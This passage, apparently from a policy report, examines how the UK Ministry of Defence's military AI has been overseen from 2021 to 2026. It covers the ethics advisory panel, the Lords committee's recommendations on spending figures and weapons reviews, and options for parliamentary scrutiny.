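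The panel met three times in 2021, once in 2022, twice in 2023, three times in 2024 and twice in 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) and *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record two of the three meetings in 2024. At the first meeting, officials had described a quarterly cycle, which would have produced about twenty meetings by the end of 2025 instead of eleven. The longest gaps, of more than nine months, came before the meetings of April 2023 and December 2025. The Strategic Defence Review was published during the second gap. When members finally discussed the review, they told the ministry that the review had missed an opportunity to recognise the ministry's responsibility for shaping norms and law on military AI.

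The panel did move somewhat from principles to practice. In September 2023 it considered a report on how three Ministry of Defence research projects had applied the ethical principles. Members warned the ministry that teams might need help to balance those principles against military necessity. In January 2024 they examined a university project to develop drones that help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. They asked how to stop medics from trusting the machine too readily and how to keep it working when communications failed.

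The February 2025 meeting was about AI agents, which can act towards a goal as well as answer questions. Members said that people would need training to disagree with an agent, and that existing tests did not compare human and AI performance well enough. In December 2025 Alexander Blanchard, who had given evidence to the Lords alongside Taddeo, presented a paper on AI tools that help commanders choose targets. He argued that a false result causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge the tool. Participants added that tools used well before the targeting decision could have an "invisible" influence on it, and that the ministry might need to track how many small AI-assisted steps led to an attack.

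These discussions are relevant to autonomous weapons and to war, as recommendation 33 required, but they dealt with research projects, guest lectures and draft policies. None of the minutes described here records a review of a particular weapon or operation. Taddeo presented her design for a stronger board, which would decide how far a system had to satisfy each ethical requirement, depending on the risk. In January 2024 officials said they were considering what they could learn from her design, but the panel remained advisory.

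At the panel's December 2025 meeting, members asked to meet more often, and the secretariat agreed to draw up a schedule. The ministry's chief scientific adviser chaired the meeting in place of the director general for transformation, and the ministry had not yet confirmed who would lead the panel after its reorganisation. The second permanent secretary, who had usually chaired the panel, also approves the riskiest AI projects under JSP 936. Under a new chair, the panel could therefore have less direct access to the decisions it most needs to influence.

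### Has an expert group replaced the panel?

In the autumn of 2026 Drone Wars UK reported that the Ministry of Defence had replaced the ethics panel with the new AI Expert Advisory Group, "experts apparently being preferred to ethics". Drone Wars UK may well be right, but the official announcement of 10 June 2026 only partly supports the claim. The ministry said it would establish the group "building on the foundations" of the ethics panel, but did not say it would abolish the panel. In August the panel's official page still described it in the present tense.

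If the group does take over, its remit sounds less critical than the panel's. Under its terms of reference, the panel was to provide scrutiny and challenge, while the group is to help the ministry embed responsible use as it expands its AI. The campaigners overstate the contrast between experts and ethics, since the group will include specialists in ethics and the panel had technologists. But the panel's terms reserved a place for expertise in human rights. The announcement does not mention such expertise, any names or whether the group will publish minutes. Unless the ministry carries over the panel's practice, it could lose the openness that members spent three years asking for.

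### "Not widespread practice"

In Recommendation 35, the committee asked the government to engage with the public on AI-enabled autonomous weapons and to keep ethics central to its policy. The Ministry of Defence replied that it was "not widespread practice within Defence" to engage with the public through consultation or polling, and that defence work limited how much it could involve outsiders. It said it learned about different views through the ethics panel, public events such as the annual AI Summit, contacts with universities and civil society, and other people's research.

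The ministry cited only one survey, the government's annual tracker of public attitudes to data and AI in general. It gave no evidence of what the public thinks about military AI, but wrote that only a safe and responsible approach would match "the values of the British public". Drone Wars UK, a critic of the ministry, also cited no poll when it wrote in 2026 that the British public "wants and expects" its forces to follow international law.

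There is a reasonable case for leaving the matter to ministers and their advisers. Voters choose a government partly so they do not have to study every weapon themselves, and much of the relevant information is secret. A poll could also mislead, because people would probably answer differently about a machine that chooses whom to kill and one that shoots down missiles heading for a ship, although both could count as autonomous weapons. The ministry's refusal to define the term makes it even harder to word a fair question.

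These are good reasons not to let a poll decide policy, but the committee had asked only for engagement. Experts can estimate how often a system will fail, but they have no special authority on how much risk society should accept. Lord Browne had that question in mind when he asked about "the tolerance of our society". The ministry could explain a few unclassified cases to a randomly chosen group of citizens, let them question both supporters and critics, and publish the group's conclusions. Ministers would still decide, but they would know more about the values they claim to follow.

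Critics thought the ministry listened mainly to people who agreed with it. Drone Wars UK said the ministry would engage with a technical community that largely supported it and would politely ignore critical opinions from anyone else. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that "responsibility" had become a substitute for deeper engagement with ethics, and that the government acknowledged only the parts of the debate it wanted to hear. Moyes's seat on the panel and Taddeo's evidence show that the ministry did invite some critics, but it kept control of the agenda and did not have to explain why it rejected their advice.

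Drone Wars UK made a similar complaint about the committee, whose members it said came "entirely from the core of the UK's political and security establishment". This is largely fair, since they included a former defence secretary and a former head of the armed forces. It is also somewhat ironic that an unelected chamber asked for democratic endorsement. The members' backgrounds may have made their recommendations more moderate. But the committee took evidence from Drone Wars UK and Amnesty International, and it reached much the same view of the panel's secrecy as the campaigners did. The members' backgrounds also made that view harder for the ministry to dismiss.

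If the ministry relies on elections and expert advice instead of asking the public, Parliament has to be able to find out what ministers have decided and what advice they turned down.

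## What could Parliament see and question?

No law requires the Ministry of Defence to get Parliament's consent before it buys or uses a particular weapon. Parliament approves the ministry's money and makes ministers explain how they use it. To strengthen this oversight, the Lords committee asked for yearly figures on AI spending, evidence that the legal review process for weapons works for AI, and enough time and information for Parliament to examine policy.

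### Questions, committees and budgets

Any MP or peer can put a written question to a minister, and narrow questions tend to get better answers. In September 2025 a minister answered a question about AI at the ministry's equipment-buying arm by naming a Microsoft service it used, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence Equipment and Support* (2025). UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) records a broader question about how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office minister listed discussions at the UN, in NATO and elsewhere, but did not name any rule they had produced. In the Commons chamber, an MP asked for an assessment of whether the regulations on autonomous weapons were adequate. The armed forces minister replied that Britain would always comply with them, according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

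Select committees can press harder, because they question ministers and officials at length and publish their findings. The Commons Defence Committee examines the ministry's "expenditure, administration, and policy", according to UK Parliament's *Defence Committee*. The Public Accounts Committee examines whether departments spend money properly. In March 2026 its chair said that the ministry had spent £60.2 billion in 2024-25 and that the state auditor had qualified his opinion on the accounts over two issues, according to a transcript from Beyond the Vote (2026). The ministry had also failed to publish the detailed spending plans it had promised by autumn 2025.

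The Commons votes on the ministry's budget through documents called estimates. These group the money under broad headings such as staff and equipment, so MPs cannot tell from them how much goes to AI. Ministers can brief a committee in private on secret matters, but its members cannot then use that information in public.

### The AI in a smartphone

The Lords committee said that without spending figures it was hard to judge whether the Ministry of Defence was spending enough on AI or to compare its spending with that of other countries (conclusion 1). It asked for an annual total in the ministry's regular bulletin of financial statistics (recommendation 2). The ministry replied that providing an authoritative figure would be "extremely challenging", because AI is usually one component of a larger system. It compared the task to putting a value on the AI in a smartphone, and said it was exploring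 "medium-term solutions".

The analogy holds for someone who buys a finished phone, but the ministry is often closer to the position of the phone's manufacturer. The manufacturer knows what it spends on AI engineers and software licences. The ministry commissions much of its equipment and can ask suppliers to break down their costs.

The ministry could get a partial figure for AI spending by having officials tag each contract as mainly AI, partly AI or neither when they sign it. A £2 million contract for the tank-recognition tool would count in full. If the same tool were part of a £500 million order for armoured vehicles, the supplier could price the software separately. Otherwise, the ministry could list the order as partly AI and leave it out of the total.

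The resulting figure would be too low, because it would leave out the ministry's own staff and any AI that suppliers had not priced. It would also be a poor basis for comparing Britain with other countries, which would count AI spending differently. But if the ministry used the same rules each year, Parliament could see roughly whether spending was rising and which companies received it.

Lord Stevens of Birmingham, who did not sit on the committee, took the ministry's side when the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. He said AI would become so widespread that its cost would be "financially impossible to demarcate", according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. This objection will get stronger with time, because once nearly all software contains some AI, Parliament will learn very little from tagging it. A list of the main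 projects would then be more useful than a spending total.

The Earl of Minto, the minister who answered the debate, said the ministry had tripled its spending on AI research over three years, to more than £54 million in the last financial year, and had spent £115 million over the whole period. It had about 250 AI projects under way or soon to start. Outside pure research, he said, the investment was "probably" nearer to £400 million.

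So the ministry could count part of its spending. The £400 million is much less useful than the research figures, because Minto did not say what it included or which years it covered. It equals about 0.7% of the ministry's 2024-25 spending if it was for one year, or about 0.2% a year if it was for three. Ministers have since announced budgets for particular programmes, such as the £100 million for Taskforce RAID, but these do not add up to a total for AI. MPs also know little about the companies that receive the money. The Commons Defence Committee told the House in January 2025 that it had no clear idea of the size of Britain's defence AI sector, according to Hansard.

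### Weapons that keep learning

In Recommendation 22, the committee asked the government to demonstrate to Parliament that Article 36 reviews of new weapons worked for autonomous weapons with AI, particularly those that keep learning after deployment. It also wanted thresholds that would trigger a new review. Serving military lawyers at the ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the reviews, and their conclusions inform the instructions for using each weapon, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*.

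The Ministry of Defence accepted that learning systems might pose "particular challenges" and that its reviews would have to adapt. It said reviews were not "simple 'review and release' events". It promised a new review after a material update, but set no thresholds and did not say who would decide what counted as material.

The reference to updates also leaves a gap. Suppose an armed drone carries a version of the tank tool that keeps learning in the field. When the lawyers reviewed it, it mistook one in every 100 civilian trucks for a tank. A month later it mistakes three, though nobody has installed an update. A threshold would require the forces to test the drone every week, say, and send it back to the lawyers if it mistook more than two in every 100. They would also need a rule for changes of use, since a drone that is lawful in open desert may not be lawful in a town. The ministry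 could stop the model from changing in the field by freezing it in service and letting it learn only between tested versions, but it did not commit to that in its reply.

The ministry has good reasons not to publish a single threshold for all weapons. A missile-defence system at sea and a drone over a town need different limits, and an enemy who knew them might learn how to exploit them. But the ministry could set a secret threshold for each weapon and still tell Parliament who sets the thresholds, how often the forces run tests and how many weapons have gone back for review. Instead, it cited the evidence and private briefings it had given the inquiry as proof of its openness. The committee already had these when it wrote recommendation 22, and evidently found them insufficient.

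### Secrecy and a Friday afternoon

In recommendation 34, the committee told the government to give Parliament enough time and information to scrutinise its AI policy. It accepted that some of it would be highly sensitive, but said there were established ways to handle such material and that ministers must not use secrecy "to sidestep accountability". The ministry called parliamentary accountability "of paramount importance" and promised to share "suitable information" about classified programmes "via appropriate mechanisms". It did not offer parliamentary time, or say what information was suitable, which mechanisms it meant or who would choose them.

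The Lords did debate the report, but the debate began at 1.17 on a Friday afternoon and was the last business of the day. Lord Lisvane said that the government had accepted the recommendation on accountability but that they "seemingly make no effort to show how accountability would be achieved". He wanted Parliament to anticipate problems instead of reacting to them.

Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, called the government's response "tepid and, on occasion, wrong" and complained that it had ignored his request for a formal way of keeping the report up to date. The report mentioned Nvidia, which designs AI chips, only in a footnote, and by the time of the debate Nvidia was the third most valuable company on the US stock market. Mitchell said the committee had not noticed Anduril at all, whose weapons were by then in use in Ukraine. He asked Minto to suggest a structure for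 continuous review, but Minto did not.

Several speakers, including Lord Browne and Lord Clement-Jones, pressed the minister to define autonomous weapons. Baroness Anderson, speaking for the Labour opposition, asked whether the minister would at least consider an agreed framework. She also asked what new processes would keep humans accountable if some weapons became fully autonomous.

Others worried about too much scrutiny. Stevens thought Parliament should accept more risk in military trials and spare officials "post-hoc 'Gotcha' censure" when they tried new procurement methods. The Earl of Erroll said scrutiny was necessary but that Parliament was "no good at scrutinising at high speed". He is right that peers could not vet every update to a model, but the committee had asked for scrutiny of policy, and the rules for testing and approving updates change far more slowly than the models.

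Minto conceded little beyond what the written response had. He confirmed that the ministry had published the ethics panel's minutes, promised that its new rules on governance and reporting would come that year, and said he would write to Clement-Jones about his questions on international law. He again refused to define autonomous weapons, and said that a quick international agreement on them would be "a gift to our adversaries". The spending figures were the main new information he gave Parliament. Labour won a general election less than three months later, which left ministers from Anderson's own party to answer her questions.

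### Who follows up?

Lisvane ended the debate by predicting that the Lords would have to return to the subject before long. His own committee had been dissolved. As a partial remedy, the Lords Liaison Committee can take up a dissolved committee's recommendations, as it did in December 2020 for an earlier Lords report on AI. A similar follow-up on weapons would let peers ask ministers what had happened to the thresholds and the spending figures.

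The Commons Defence Committee was the obvious body to take over. The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee transcript shows that its sub-committee questioned the right people about AI, namely Cartlidge, Lincoln and Copinger-Symes. The MPs left ethics and lethal force to the Lords, which sensibly avoided repeating work but meant that they did not check whether the ministry had carried out the Lords' recommendations on safety and accountability.

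Other bodies have examined some of these issues. In September 2025 an informal group of MPs and peers heard from an RAF officer, a defence AI company and a military ethicist, among others, according to the APPG on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in Military and Defence* (2025). Such groups have no power to make ministers attend or reply. The Commons science committee might have taken an interest, but the government closed the department it oversaw. The committee's official remit was due to shrink to the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026).

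Critics outside Parliament thought oversight was falling behind. Overton (2026) raised concerns about human control in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the research charity Action on Armed Violence, citing secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. Using contractors can also limit what Parliament sees, because a minister can withhold information to protect a company's commercial secrets even when national security is not at stake.

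### The nuclear model

In June 2026 the government agreed to seek a new Commons committee on nuclear weapons, an even more secret subject than military AI. If the House approved, the committee would scrutinise the spending and programmes of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise, which builds and maintains Britain's nuclear weapons and submarines (Defence Nuclear Enterprise, 2026). The Public Accounts Committee had asked for better scrutiny in 2024. MPs complained that published information on some nuclear programmes was "too vague to allow Parliament to understand and challenge" them, according to UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*. The ministry had also published no annual update on its nuclear programmes for 2023 or 2024 (British Pugwash, *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE*, 2026).

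The UK Government (2026) told the chair of the Lords defence committee by letter that the prime minister would appoint the proposed committee's members, who would meet only in private. They would report their findings only to the prime minister and the defence secretary. They would publish only an annual summary of their work, which they would have to agree with the government. Jarvis and Campbell (2026), the defence secretary and the leader of the Commons, added later that month that the committee would have no power to share information with other committees. It could appoint specialist advisers, who might include peers.

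In September the government was still working with Parliament to set up the committee, according to *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending places much public money* (Allison, 2026). By then Britain had its third defence secretary since the start of June, which makes it harder for Parliament to hold any one minister to a promise.

Parts of this model would suit AI. Members with access to classified material could look at test results and thresholds for legal review, and ask the lawyers how they reached a decision. Advisers would be even more useful than on nuclear programmes, since few MPs can judge a machine-learning test themselves. The state auditor could report to the committee on secret AI projects, as the government intends for nuclear ones.

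The nuclear programme, however, is much easier to mark out than military AI. It has its own protected budget and spent £12 billion in 2025-26. AI runs through hundreds of projects, and it would be hard to write a "tightly defined remit" for autonomous weapons while the ministry declines to define them. The committee could be given every project with a "critical" or "severe" ethical risk under JSP 936. But a team that scored its own project too low would then keep it from MPs as well.

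The ban on sharing information would do more damage in AI than in nuclear weapons. If the secret committee found that a supplier's target-recognition model failed in deserts, it could not warn the Defence Committee, which might be examining an unclassified product built on the same model. The secrecy would also do little to build the public confidence that the Lords wanted. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, would be a better example to follow because it publishes reports with the sensitive passages removed. Much defence AI does not need this degree of secrecy, and the Defence Committee could examine it in public.

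Any committee would still depend on what the ministry records. In November 2026 a freedom of information request revealed that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces, Thomas reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (2026). If an MP asked how many of the ministry's policy papers on autonomous weapons an AI model had helped to write, the ministry would have no central record from which to answer. The finding does not show that the ministry fails to track AI in weapons, and it is reasonable to hold a document's author responsible for its contents. The ministry said in 2025 that intelligence assessments that used AI had to meet the same standards of rigour and auditability as any others, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2025).
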